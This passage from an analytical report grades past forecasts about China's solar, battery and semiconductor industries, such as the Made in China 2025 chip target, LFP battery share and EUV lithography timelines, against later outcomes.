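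To estimate the loss, Hart modelled a world in which First Solar's type of thin film kept 10% of production from 2007. In 2006 this thin film cost half as much as silicon, although manufacturers had made only about 1/200 as much of it. In the model, its cumulative output rises to about a ninth of silicon's, which means it doubles about 4.5 more times than silicon's does. If each doubling cuts either technology's cost by 20% (a 20% learning rate), thin film's cost relative to silicon falls to 0.5 × 0.8^4.5, or about 0.18, making it roughly 80% cheaper than silicon by 2016.

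That result is hard to believe. With a 5% share, which is probably close to First Solar's real share, the model still makes thin film 75% cheaper than silicon. But in Hart's data, thin film and silicon cost the same by 2014. The model matches this only when he raises silicon's learning rate to 40%. At that rate, a second company as successful as First Solar would have made thin film about 15% cheaper in 2016, a worthwhile saving but far below the 80% in the main version. Hart could reply that silicon's learning rate was that high only because of China's subsidised expansion. He also says that thin film may be too difficult to manufacture at scale.

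Technical progress did not slow as patenting collapsed. The average module converted about 14% of sunlight into electricity in 2008 and 18% in 2020, and the most common new type now converts 23.5%. That type overtook the previous standard design only in 2024, so low margins did not stop factories from changing technology. Hart seems to have been right that the range of technologies would stay narrow, but wrong if he expected silicon to block the next technology. Tandem cells use silicon as their base, and the industry roadmap forecasts mass production around 2027.

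Factories could make about 1,460 gigawatts of modules a year at the end of 2025 but shipped only 706 that year. PV Tech's *World adds 664GW solar PV capacity 2025 exceeds 3TW cumulative capacity* reports that price competition made production unprofitable for many leading manufacturers. China's industry association is trying to stop this competition. LONGi has continued to set records, but companies can benefit from earlier research for several years. If the losses lead them to cut research now, the effect may not show until about 2030.

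None of the thin-film forecasts in the table mentions China in its main claim. They are evidence against China's critics only because they implied that Chinese factories had chosen the wrong technology.

| Forecast | Date | Outcome | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon remains a formidable competitor (Swanson) | 2009 | Over 95% of the market by 2020 | Held |
| Thin film reaches 31% by 2013 (iSuppli) | 2009 | About 10% | Failed |
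| Thin film reaches 30% by 2013 (GTM Research) | 2010 | About 10% | Failed |
| Thin film reaches 38% by 2020 (GBI Research) | 2010 | Under 5% | Failed |
| China cannot be a global innovation leader (Gupta and Wang) | 2013 | LONGi took the silicon efficiency record in 2022; China already made most cells in 2013 | Held for a time, for solar |

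## Who was expected to lead in batteries?

Batteries have a similar history to solar panels. Researchers in the United States, Europe and Japan did the early science, and Chinese factories later made batteries cheap, with prices falling along the same kind of learning curve. But some of the boldest battery forecasts came from American and European officials who wanted their countries to catch up with Asia.

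### Nickel or iron

A lithium-ion battery works by moving lithium ions through a liquid between two electrodes, an anode and a cathode. Most anodes are graphite, so the main choice is the cathode. Nickel-based cathodes, which usually contain cobalt, store more energy per kilogram, which gives a car more range. Lithium iron phosphate (LFP) cathodes use cheaper metals, can be recharged more times and are less likely to catch fire, but the battery is heavier.

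The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026) that the latest nickel-based cells store up to 265 watt-hours per kilogram and the latest LFP cells up to 205. A 60 kilowatt-hour car battery would therefore need about 226 kilograms of nickel-based cells or 293 kilograms of LFP cells. LFP packs cost over 40% less per kilowatt-hour in 2025, but this comparison overstates LFP's price advantage in cars because it includes grid batteries, which don't have to be light.

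The founding inventions came from the United States, Britain and Japan, not China. Stanley Whittingham, a British chemist at the American oil company Exxon, built a rechargeable lithium battery in the 1970s. In 1980 John Goodenough, an American at Oxford, reported the cobalt cathode that made lithium-ion batteries practical. Akira Yoshino of Japan's Asahi Kasei paired it with a safer carbon anode in 1985, and Sony sold the first lithium-ion batteries in 1991. Goodenough's group, by then at the University of Texas, published the LFP cathode in 1997. An MIT spin-off, A123, was among the first companies to make LFP cells powerful enough for cars.

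In 2010, Japan and South Korea made about 80% of the world's advanced lithium-ion batteries, China 12% and the United States 2%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Battery Manufacturing for Hybrid and Electric Vehicles* (2013). A US energy official named Rogers complained in MIT Technology Review's *Recovery Act has bolstered clean energy* (2010) that "we've allowed 99 percent of battery manufacturing to move over to Asia."

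### The American target of 40%

President Obama's stimulus programme, the Recovery Act of 2009, put $2.4 billion into battery and electric-car projects. In July 2010, the Department of Energy said in *The Recovery Act* (2010) that the United States would have 20% of the world's capacity for advanced vehicle batteries by 2012 and 40% by 2015. The White House summarised this target as "up to 40 percent", which any smaller share would also satisfy.

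Several of the companies failed before they reached full production. A123 and EnerDel both filed for bankruptcy in 2012, and Wanxiang, a Chinese maker of car parts, bought most of A123. South Korea's LG Chem built a plant in Michigan but had made no cells there by the spring of 2013, because it was still supplying General Motors from Korea. Johnson Controls did better and was hiring a third shift. The United States probably had less than a fifth of world capacity in 2015, and it had 6 or 7% of all lithium-ion capacity in 2025.

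The main problem was a lack of buyers. Obama wanted a million plug-in cars on American roads by 2015, but there were only about 80,000 at the start of 2013. Tyrepress' *Are Automotive Battery Manufacturers Facing Overcapacity?* (2010) reported that the German consultancy Roland Berger had warned of a battery glut in March 2010, four months before the department announced its target. Even Roland Berger's aggressive scenario projected no more than 1.2 million plug-in vehicles in the main markets by 2015, and drivers worldwide bought about half that number. The National Academies also treated demand as the central question for the new American factories.

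The department's forecast of battery prices was much better. It expected the battery for a car with a range of 100 miles to fall from about $33,000 in 2009 to $10,000 by the end of 2015. At the three miles per kilowatt-hour it assumed, that is a fall from $1,000 to $300 per kilowatt-hour. The research firm BloombergNEF found an average below $300 in 2016, which is within the 30% margin. The department's price chart runs to 2030, and its last figure works out at $100. In *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*, Kothari reports that electric-car packs averaged $104 in 2026, according to BloombergNEF's latest survey. That is already well below $100 in 2010 money. American factories contributed little to the fall in price.

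### Would Japan and South Korea keep their lead?

Around 2011, the consultancy Roland Berger forecast which companies would control the car battery market in 2015. Gardner Business Media's *Lithium-Ion Battery Market May Top $9 Billion by 2015* lists five with a combined share of about 70%: AESC, a joint venture of Japan's Nissan and NEC (20%); LG Chem (15%); Panasonic with Sanyo (13%); A123 (11%); and SB LiMotive, a joint venture of Samsung and Germany's Bosch (9%). Roland Berger expected all Chinese manufacturers together to hold about 8%, according to *Consolidation in the lithium-ion battery market*.

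A123 soon went bankrupt, and Samsung and Bosch ended their venture in 2012, but otherwise the forecast looked sensible for three years. Panasonic supplied 2,726 megawatt-hours in 2014, AESC 1,620 and LG Chem 886, according to figures from the research firm IDTechEx published in Power Systems Design. BYD, a Chinese company that makes batteries and cars, supplied 461, about 7% of the total for the six manufacturers listed.

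The forecast for 2015 was wrong. China sold about 330,000 electric vehicles that year, more than four times as many as in 2014. About a third were buses and other commercial vehicles, and a bus needs a battery several times the size of a car's. Chinese manufacturers supplied most of these batteries, so they probably had more than half of the world market, and well over 8% even without the buses.

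A partner in Roland Berger's Dutch office said at the time that China could well be the biggest market for electric vehicles in 2020. Roland Berger's mistake was to assume that foreign firms would supply that market. It could hardly have named the eventual leader, CATL, which Robin Zeng founded only in 2011. Zeng had already co-founded a successful maker of phone batteries that belonged to Japan's TDK, so CATL started with more know-how than its age suggests. By August 2018, Roland Berger's *E-mobility Index 2018* (2018) ranked China first for industry and market, and France first for technology.

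Navigant, a research firm that the Congressional Research Service quoted in 2013, expected the Asia Pacific region to remain the leader in lithium-ion batteries. The region did stay in the lead, but it includes Japan, South Korea and China, so the forecast would have been correct whichever of them led.

### Musk on BYD

The best-known dismissal of a Chinese battery company came from Elon Musk, the head of the American electric-car maker Tesla. When a Bloomberg interviewer asked him about BYD in November 2011, he laughed and said, "Have you seen their car?" South China Morning Post's *China EV war* identifies the car as the e6, which could travel 370 kilometres on a charge but took more than eight seconds to reach 97 kilometres an hour. Musk called its technology "not very strong". According to CNBC's *Musk once laughed off BYD as a threat*, he also said BYD should concentrate on not dying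 in China.

Most of this described BYD as it was in 2011, and some of it was fair. BYD's profit fell by over 90% the following year. Only his statement that he didn't see BYD as a competitor resembles a forecast, and he gave no date for it. Under the ten-year rule, the verdict depends on whether sales are compared worldwide or in China. Tesla was still far ahead in fully electric cars worldwide when the ten years ended in 2021. But BYD was outselling Tesla in China by 2016, and in 2018 it sold roughly 100,000 fully electric cars, almost all in China, where Tesla sold about 15,000. Tesla's imported cars cost far more, so the two companies had few buyers in common until Tesla's Shanghai factory opened at the end of 2019. BYD passed Tesla worldwide in the last quarter of 2023 and for a full year in 2025. When the clip resurfaced in May 2023, Musk replied that BYD's cars were "highly competitive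 these days" (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk admits BYD cars ‘are highly competitive these days’*).

Musk was talking about one company and one car, and Tesla started buying LFP cells from China's CATL in 2020, but people often retell the story as an American underestimating China.

### Why LFP came back

In the late 2010s LFP appeared to be losing. In 2015 the Chinese government had begun to link its subsidies to driving range, which favoured nickel-based cells. McKinsey's *The battery chemistries powering the future of electric vehicles* puts their share of the Chinese market at about 90% by 2019, though this probably covers only cars. Carmakers elsewhere had preferred nickel for a decade. Renault had ruled out LFP, according to Autocar's *Does China hold the key to cheaper EV batteries?*, but changed its mind in 2024.

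Few analysts seem to have written that LFP had no future. The most cautious dated forecast came from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, which in August 2020 expected LFP to keep more than 20% of the electric-vehicle market through 2025, according to BEST Magazine. The real share in 2025 was over 55%. Wood Mackenzie's forecast for grid batteries was even further off. *LFP to overtake NMC as dominant stationary storage chemistry by 2030* gives LFP "more than 30%" of that market in 2030, but LFP already had over 90% in 2025. Both forecasts are true as worded, but they would have misled anyone planning a factory.

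A year earlier, PreScouter's *State of the Electric Vehicle Lithium Ion Battery Market* (June 2019) predicted that LFP would have the largest share of electric-vehicle batteries by 2030. This was a much better forecast. It was bold when carmakers were still moving to nickel, and it came true at least five years early.

Most forecasters compared battery cells rather than the whole packs that drivers buy. Manufacturers used to group cells into modules, each with its own casing, and then assemble the modules into a pack. CATL introduced a cell-to-pack design without modules in 2019, and BYD followed in 2020 with long, thin cells that also stiffen the pack. Suppose an LFP cell stores 170 watt-hours per kilogram. If cells make up 65% of the pack's weight, the pack stores about 110 watt-hours per kilogram. If they make up 85%, it stores about 145, which is close to what a pack of nickel-based cells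 would store under the old design if each cell held 240 watt-hours per kilogram. Nickel-based packs can leave out modules too, but they usually need more fire protection, so they gain less. By McKinsey's figures, packs in the best-selling LFP cars improved from about 80 watt-hours per kilogram in 2014 to 140 in 2023.

Buses also kept LFP in use in China. Range and weight matter less for a bus that returns to the same depot every night, so bus makers stayed with LFP when carmakers moved away from it. In 2019 LFP still made up about a third of the battery capacity installed in Chinese vehicles. BYD and CATL could therefore keep improving their production lines until cheaper cars needed the same cells. Exports became easier around 2022, when the main LFP patents expired.

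The Chinese government also protected local manufacturers. From 2015 it kept a list of approved battery makers, all of them Chinese, and soon made the list a condition for subsidies. LG Chem and Samsung had just opened battery factories in China, but the list gave carmakers there little reason to buy from them. By the time the government dropped the list in 2019, CATL was the world's largest maker of electric-vehicle batteries. China therefore had two of Lee and Malerba's windows of opportunity at once, a surge of new buyers and a change in policy. Forecasters in 2011 could have expected the new buyers, but the list would have been much harder to foresee.

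### Europe and Northvolt

Two former Tesla executives founded Northvolt in Sweden in 2016 to give Europe a battery maker of its own. The company aimed for a quarter of the European market by 2030 and raised about $15 billion from investors, lenders and governments. Its first factory had a planned capacity of 16 gigawatt-hours a year, but in 2023 it made less than 1% of that. BMW cancelled a €2 billion order in 2024, and Northvolt went bankrupt in March 2025.

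Northvolt's failure fits the argument about tacit knowledge better than most of the Chinese cases do. The company could buy the machines, many of them from a Chinese supplier, but it could not make them produce enough good cells. A factory that scraps half its cells spends twice as much on each good cell as it would with no waste, while one that scraps 10% spends only 1.1 times as much. IEA's *Global battery markets are growing strongly* (2026) reports that average yields in China are well above 90%, and that production costs in Europe and the United States are up to 50% higher than in China. Even experienced manufacturers take longer to start up a factory where trained workers and equipment engineers are scarce.

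European officials had been confident too. In November 2020 Maroš Šefčovič, the European Commission vice-president responsible for batteries, said that by 2025 the EU could make enough cells for its own carmakers and even export some. The planned factories were to supply at least six million electric cars a year. According to the IEA, the EU had about 260 gigawatt-hours of capacity at the end of 2025. The average battery-powered car there carries almost 70 kilowatt-hours, so that would supply fewer than four million cars a year even if every factory ran at full capacity.

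Europe made about 120 gigawatt-hours of batteries in 2025, roughly 7% of the world's total, while electric vehicles in the EU needed about 175. Korean and Chinese companies with factories in Europe made much of that output. With the 30% margin, Šefčovič's forecast has until about the middle of 2027 to come true, but output would have to rise by almost half to meet even 2025's demand.

### Is China's lead invention or volume?

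Chinese companies now sell most of the world's electric-vehicle batteries. From January to October 2026 CATL had 38.4% of the market and BYD 15.6%, according to data from the research firm SNE in Sina Auto's *全球EV电池市场* (2026). The seven Chinese companies in the top ten together had 73.6%, compared with 12.0% for South Korea's three manufacturers and 3.5% for Panasonic. LFP's share had risen to 57.3% by August, according to SNE data in 황's *글로벌 EV 배터리 19.7% 성장⋯中 7개사 점유율 73.3%* (2026).

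Battery packs of all kinds cost an average of $88 per kilowatt-hour in China in 2026, $130 in Europe and $145 in North America, where tariffs raised the price. The world average was $117, up from $111 in 2025 but 92% below the 2010 average after adjusting for inflation, according to EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026).

CATL's operating margin was 18% in 2025, whereas the Chinese leaders in solar often sell at a loss. LG's battery business would have lost money without American tax credits. Some of CATL's suppliers sell at a loss, which lowers its costs, but probably not by much. The cathode material is 25 to 30% of the cost of making an LFP cell, so if its price rose by a fifth, the cell would cost only 5 or 6% more.

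In some areas Chinese companies lead in technology as well as volume. They led in cell-to-pack design, and the IEA considers them the leaders in LFP innovation. They also lead in charging speed. In March 2025 BYD presented a car that it said could gain 400 kilometres of range in five minutes, and a month later CATL announced a battery that it said could gain 520 kilometres in the same time. Both companies used China's generous range test, but a new Mercedes that charged unusually fast for a European car needed ten minutes to gain 325 kilometres.

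China's lead in sodium-ion batteries is mainly in production. The batteries replace lithium with sodium, which is cheap and plentiful, and keep about 90% of their capacity at −40°C. They store less energy than lithium-ion batteries, up to 175 watt-hours per kilogram, so an average SUV could travel up to 350 kilometres on one, compared with 400 to 600 on lithium-ion. Researchers in several countries developed the idea, and start-ups in Britain and France worked on it before CATL had a product. But a Chinese company sold the first sodium-ion car in late 2023, and nearly all existing and announced factories are in China. Their capacity is still just over 1% of that of lithium-ion factories.

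China's claim to lead in batteries is weakest for nickel-based and solid-state types. Korean and Japanese companies make competitive nickel-based cells, so China's larger share there mostly reflects higher output rather than better technology. Solid-state batteries replace the liquid electrolyte with a solid, which could make them safer and give cars more range. BYD plans to sell its first car with a fully solid-state battery from 2027, Toyota plans one by 2028, and Samsung has a similar schedule, but nobody has yet shown that these batteries work at scale.

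Gupta and Wang's 2013 forecast that China could not be a global innovation leader has a mixed record. It held for its full ten years on energy per kilogram, since no Chinese company had a clear lead in mass-produced cells by 2023, but it failed on pack design in about the sixth year. Wadhwa's narrower claim that Chinese companies would not create new industries holds in batteries, because Sony had started that industry in 1991.

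In the table, Musk's remark is treated as a forecast for the sake of the grade.

| Forecast | Date | Outcome | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| US has 40% of advanced vehicle battery capacity by 2015 (Department of Energy) | 2010 | Probably under 20% | Failed (official target) |
| Battery for a 100-mile car costs $10,000 by the end of 2015 (Department of Energy) | 2010 | Reached by 2016 | Held |
| Chinese makers have about 8% of the market in 2015 (Roland Berger) | about 2011 | Probably over half, including buses | Failed |
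| BYD is not a competitor to Tesla (Musk) | 2011 | BYD ahead in China by 2016, but far behind worldwide in 2021 | Held by worldwide sales, failed by sales in China |
| China cannot be a global innovation leader (Gupta and Wang) | 2013 | Led in pack design from 2019, but not in energy density by 2023 | Held for a time by pack design, held by energy density |
| Northvolt has a quarter of the European market by 2030 (company target) | late 2010s | Bankrupt in 2025 | Failed |
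| LFP has the largest share by 2030 (PreScouter) | 2019 | Over 55% in 2025 | Held |
| LFP keeps more than 20% through 2025 (Wood Mackenzie) | 2020 | Over 55% in 2025 | Held as worded, far too low as an estimate |
| EU makes enough cells for its carmakers by 2025 (Šefčovič) | 2020 | About two-thirds of what its vehicles needed | Untestable until mid-2027, likely to fail (official target) |

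## Have forecasts about China's own chip industry held up?

In April 2002, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, warned in *Export Controls* that Chinese chip factories were two years or less behind American ones, down from seven to ten years in 1986. GAO measured the gap by feature size, the smallest detail a factory can print on a chip. Smaller features let a chip hold more transistors.

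| Year | China (microns) | United States (microns) |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 5 | 1 |
| 1994–95 | 3 | 0.35 |
| 1997 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 1999 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| 2001–02 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

In these figures, Chinese factories reach 0.18 micron (180 nanometres) two or three years after American ones, so "two years or less" slightly understated the lag. It still held up as a forecast of the lag, because SMIC, a new Shanghai company that became China's largest chipmaker, was making 0.13-micron chips by about 2004.

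The estimate was much too generous as a description of the whole industry. Feature size describes the best production line in a country, but not how many chips the line makes, what share of them work (the yield) or where the equipment came from. Foreign companies were partners in five of China's eight newest chip plants, and foreign investors funded the other three, including SMIC, which had yet to reach full production. Chinese equipment was not good enough for a modern plant.

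GAO's *Export Controls* (2008) reported that SMIC could by then make 65-nanometre chips while American companies were making 45-nanometre ones, a gap it put at one generation, or one to two years. But only about 7% of Chinese output was within a generation of the frontier, and 82% of capacity was four to seven generations behind. Foreign suppliers received 97% of what Chinese chipmakers spent on equipment. No Chinese company made the lithography machines that print circuit patterns, though GAO noted that the United States no longer had a maker of advanced ones either.

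This second estimate aged badly. SMIC took until about 2012 to sell chips of the 45-nanometre generation, and it then fell further behind.

| Process node | First company in volume | SMIC | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 2011 (TSMC) | 2015 | 4 years |
| 14 nm | 2014 (Intel) | 2019 | 5 years |
| 7 nm | 2018 (TSMC) | 2022–23 | 4 to 5 years |
| 5 nm | 2020 (TSMC) | not by mid-2026 | about 6 years so far |

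If the gap had kept shrinking at the average rate implied by GAO's estimates for 1986 and 2002, China would have caught up with the leaders in about 2007. GAO did not make that projection, though its use of "rapid advances" in a subtitle could have encouraged readers to make it. China had narrowed the gap largely by bringing in foreign plants. A new plant can move a country forward several generations at once, but after that its engineers have to improve the process as fast as the leaders do to keep up.

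### The 70% target

In its 2015 Made in China 2025 plan, the Chinese government set a target of making 70% of the country's chips at home by 2025. The market research firm IC Insights estimated in *China Forecast to Fall Far Short of its “Made in China 2025” Goals* (2021) that the share was 15.9% in 2020, and forecast that it would be 19.4% in 2025.

The best figure for the outcome comes from TechInsights' *McClean Report November 2025* (2025), which continues the same series. It estimated that factories in China would make $33.6 billion of chips in 2025, or 18.4% of a $183.0 billion market. That share is one percentage point below the forecast. The estimate was made before the year ended, but no plausible revision would raise the share to the target.

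IC Insights deserves credit for ignoring the official number, but its forecast required little knowledge of Chinese technology. The share rose from 10.2% in 2010 to 15.9% in 2020, or 0.57 percentage points a year. Five more years at that rate gives 18.8%, which is slightly closer to the outcome than the forecast was.

Both figures include output from foreign-owned factories in China, such as those of Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC. Companies headquartered in China made only 36.5% of the 2020 output, or 5.9% of the market, according to EMSNow's fuller version of the bulletin. If their share of the output was the same in 2025, they supplied 6.7% of the market that year, or 9.2% if their share had grown to half.

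The home share depends just as much on how the market is defined. China buys many chips only to put them into phones and computers for export. If half the chips in the 2025 market left the country this way and all the Chinese-made ones stayed, the home share of the chips that remained would be 37%. Other definitions lower the share. IC Insights valued the Chinese market at $125 billion in 2019 and put the home share at 15.7%. The consultancy Analysys Mason said Chinese companies bought $304 billion of chips that year, and dividing the same Chinese output by that figure gives 6.5%.

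Other figures are more flattering. *中国半导体加速突围 全球份额升至27.4%* (CFi.CN, 2026), from a Chinese finance portal, puts China's chip industry at 27.4% of the world market in 2025. But Chinese industry totals usually add together the sales of chip designers, factories and packaging firms, so they can count one chip three times. *China's chip output jumps nearly 350% in a decade* (Wang, 2026) reports that China made 484 billion chips in 2025, up from 109 billion in 2015. That count gives a power-control chip costing a few cents the same weight as an AI processor.

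None of these measures comes near 70%. The target was also harder to meet than it looked in 2015, because China could not make a growing share of the most valuable chips.

### What insiders expected in 2021

Many people in the industry were less sceptical than IC Insights. Gabriel and Venturelli (2021) surveyed 48 chip suppliers, customers, investors and others for *China's semiconductor ecosystem*, an Analysys Mason study commissioned by Huawei. Of those surveyed, 40% were highly confident that China would be 70% self-sufficient in 5G phone chips by 2025, and 37% were highly confident of the same for the 7-nanometre process. Fewer than one in five had low confidence in either. Respondents were most confident about memory.

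The consultants' own forecasts were more specific, and most were too optimistic. Their summary predicted that China would be 75% self-sufficient in memory within a year, though elsewhere they allowed two to three years for the main types. They also reported that Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), the largest Chinese memory maker, planned to double its production to about 7% of world output. China was then buying about a third of the world's chips. If it also bought a third of the world's memory, YMTC's planned output could have met only about a fifth of Chinese demand, even if the company exported nothing.

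They also thought China would be self-sufficient at 28 nanometres by the end of 2021, because its first home-built lithography machine for that node was due that year. The first five such machines went to customers in 2026, and chipmakers are still testing them, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026).

The consultants were too pessimistic on one point. They wrote that N+2, a process SMIC was developing, would require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, but SMIC made it work without EUV. EUV machines print with light of a very short wavelength, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells them. The United States had pressed the Dutch government to keep the machines out of China, and ASML has never sold one there.

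### Making 7-nanometre chips without EUV

A lithography machine shines light through a patterned plate (a mask) onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. Other machines then etch the pattern into the layer below. The finest lines the machine can print in one exposure have a half-pitch (half the distance from one line to the next) of about *k* × wavelength ÷ *NA*. *NA* measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and *k* depends on the process and can't go much below 0.28.

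The best machines in Chinese factories use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. In these "immersion" machines, a layer of water under the lens raises *NA* to 1.35. The half-pitch is therefore 0.28 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or 40 nanometres, which puts the lines 80 nanometres apart. Node names no longer measure any part of the chip, and a 7-nanometre chip needs lines about 40 nanometres apart. EUV light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, can print such lines in one exposure.

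A factory without EUV can halve the distance as follows:

1. The DUV machine prints a row of ridges 80 nanometres apart.
2. A second machine covers everything, including the sides of the ridges, with a thin film.
3. An etching machine strips the film from the flat surfaces and then removes the ridges, leaving only the film that stood against their sides.
4. Each ridge has now left two thin walls, so the walls are 40 nanometres apart. The factory uses them as a stencil to etch the layer below, and makes further exposures to cut the lines where the circuit needs gaps.

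Repeating the steps halves the distance again. The factory can also print every second line, etch it, and then print the lines in between, but the second exposure has to line up with the first to within a few nanometres.

Every extra pass takes machine time and can ruin chips. Suppose a chip has ten critical layers and 99% of chips survive each pass. With one pass per layer, 90% of the chips work (0.99^10), and with four passes per layer, 67% work (0.99^40). If only 98% survive each pass, those yields fall to 82% and 45%. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that about 40% of Huawei's newest AI chips worked, up from 20% a year earlier. At a yield of 40%, each good chip costs twice as much to make as it would at 80%.

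TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips without EUV in 2018 and adopted EUV later, so people who thought China could not reach 7 nanometres without EUV had overlooked a recent example. Their case was stronger for smaller nodes. TrendForce (2025) lists 7 nanometres as the smallest node for immersion DUV, and Notebookcheck's *China's foundry capacity set to hit 30 percent by 2030* noted in 2025 that SMIC had yet to demonstrate a reliable 5-nanometre process.

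SMIC's achievement was in process engineering. According to *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, SMIC made its 7-nanometre chips with ASML machines that China had stockpiled before Dutch restrictions took effect.

### The October 2022 export controls

In October 2022 the US government cut China off from advanced AI chips and from equipment for making logic chips (those that do calculations) of the 14-nanometre generation or newer. In one of the most extreme reactions, a Chinese technology entrepreneur declared in a thread, widely shared in English translation, that American staff had resigned en masse and that China's chip industry had no chance of survival. The industry survived easily, and in the first half of 2026 its foundries ran at full capacity and raised prices, mostly on older kinds of chip (Hsiao 2026, *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument,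 not the self-sufficiency one*).

It is harder to judge whether the American government has achieved its own aim. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes that aim as keeping China at least a generation behind in chipmaking. By that measure the controls are working so far, because SMIC is at 7 nanometres while TSMC has moved through 5 and 3 to 2. But if the aim was to stop China making anything more advanced than 14-nanometre chips, the controls failed from the start, since SMIC was already producing simple 7-nanometre chips for cryptocurrency mining in the summer of 2022.

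In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. The next month Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, told a congressional hearing that the government had no evidence China could make such chips "at scale". Her statement was about evidence, so it doesn't get a grade. Many people took it to mean that China could not make the chips in quantity, which soon proved wrong. Huawei went on to sell millions of phones with SMIC's processors, and Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* reports that SMIC is expanding its 7-nanometre and 14-nanometre plants in Beijing. In April 2024 Raimondo said the chip was years behind American ones, which was fair, since TSMC had made Apple's first 7-nanometre phone processor in 2018.

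China's lag predates the controls, though the controls seem to have made it worse. SMIC was already five years late at 14 nanometres in 2019, when it could still buy almost any machine except EUV. People involved in China's EUV project told Reuters that the restrictions had slowed progress for years and limited Huawei's output of advanced chips. These sources had no obvious reason to exaggerate the effect.

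### How long will EUV take?

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, suggested in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind. In April 2025 he said China would need "many, many years" to develop EUV, which is too vague to score. ASML had reasons to err in both directions, because a long estimate reassures investors while a short one supports its argument that export bans only push China to build its own machines.

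In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. The prototype filled nearly a whole factory floor and produced EUV light, but it had not made a working chip. It contained parts from old ASML machines and lacked focusing mirrors as good as those that Germany's Zeiss makes for ASML. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

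Reuters wrote that this was years sooner than the decade analysts had expected China to need. But the analysts were estimating how long China would take to match Western chipmaking, while 2028 and 2030 are dates for the first working chips from a prototype. Reuters also reported that ASML had a working prototype in 2001 and that its machines produced their first commercial chips in 2019. If China needed the same 18 years, it would produce its first commercial chips in 2043.

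That is probably too slow, because China knows which approach works. ASML, for example, tried xenon in its light source before it settled on tin. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) starts from later ASML milestones, which gives a gap of 12 to 14 years and puts large-scale commercial use of Chinese EUV machines in 2037 to 2039. Low, Turner and Dean treat these dates as a starting point to adjust. Poached engineers, state money and AI tools could make China faster, while inexperienced suppliers could make it slower. One company's history is a weak basis for a forecast, but they at least define the event they are forecasting. They also quote Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, who predicted in March 2026 that China would have "pre-commercial" EUV tools by 2030. They point out that "pre-commercial" would have described ASML's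 machines at any time from 2006 to 2019.

Under the margin for ranges, Fouquet's estimate of 10 to 15 years holds if China reaches ASML's 2024 level between 2034 and 2039. The evidence from 2026 fits the estimate fairly well. UBS analysts thought China unlikely to develop EUV machines within a decade, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). In October a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a 15-watt EUV light source. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts it three to five years from mass production. ASML needed about 250 watts for commercial production, and a 15-watt source would take roughly 17 times as long as that to expose each wafer.

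Announcements like this one have a poor record. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, Jo (2026) cites Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul. Ahn said that China had caused a stir a few years earlier with a less advanced lithography machine, but had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production. Ahn thought such claims were partly meant to persuade the United States that its restrictions were pointless, and a colleague at Seoul National University added that state-funded projects have to show results. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) notes that rumours of Huawei mass-producing EUV machines in 2026 also came to nothing.

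### Different lags for different products

By late 2026 "China's chip industry" covered businesses at very different distances from the frontier.

| Product | Chinese milestone | Leader's date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic chips | 7 nm in a phone, 2023 (SMIC) | 2018 (TSMC) | 5 years |
| DRAM memory | DDR5, about the end of 2024 (CXMT) | 2020 (SK Hynix) | about 4 years |
| Flash memory | More than 200 layers, 2022 (YMTC) | 2022 (Micron) | under a year |
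| AI chips | About four-fifths of the H100's speed, 2025 (Huawei) | 2022 (Nvidia) | about 3 years or more |
| Immersion DUV machines | First deliveries, 2026 (Aishengna) | 2004 (ASML) | 22 years |
| EUV machines | Prototype, 2025 (state project) | 2001 (ASML) | 24 years |

China may need less than two decades to catch up in machines, because a follower can repeat 20 years of development much faster than the leader completed it.

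China is much closer to the frontier in memory chips than in logic chips. According to a DIGITIMES headline of August 2026, the gap between China's CXMT and South Korea's SK Hynix was less than 1% in a benchmark test of DDR5, the current standard for computer memory. The test measured speed, so it is weak evidence about cost or about the stacked memory that AI chips need.

China's lag in AI chips depends on the number format used to compare them. Huawei's 910C, which joins two processors in one package, comes fairly close to Nvidia's H100 when both use 16-bit numbers. Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, introduced the H100 in 2022. Many AI systems now use 8-bit numbers, which are faster to process. According to the roadmap Huawei published in September 2025, its first chip to match the H100 with 8-bit numbers is due at the end of 2027, five years after the H100.

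Chinese equipment makers have quickly gained market share at home. They supplied 35% of the tools installed in Chinese chip factories in 2025, up from about 25% a year earlier, according to *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026). Their share had passed 40% in etching and thin-film deposition, according to *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment* (van Gerven, 2026). Some of this growth is forced, because the government reportedly approves new production lines only if at least half the equipment is Chinese. YMTC, which bought about half its equipment from American companies before the 2022 restrictions, is now moving to plants with mostly Chinese tools.

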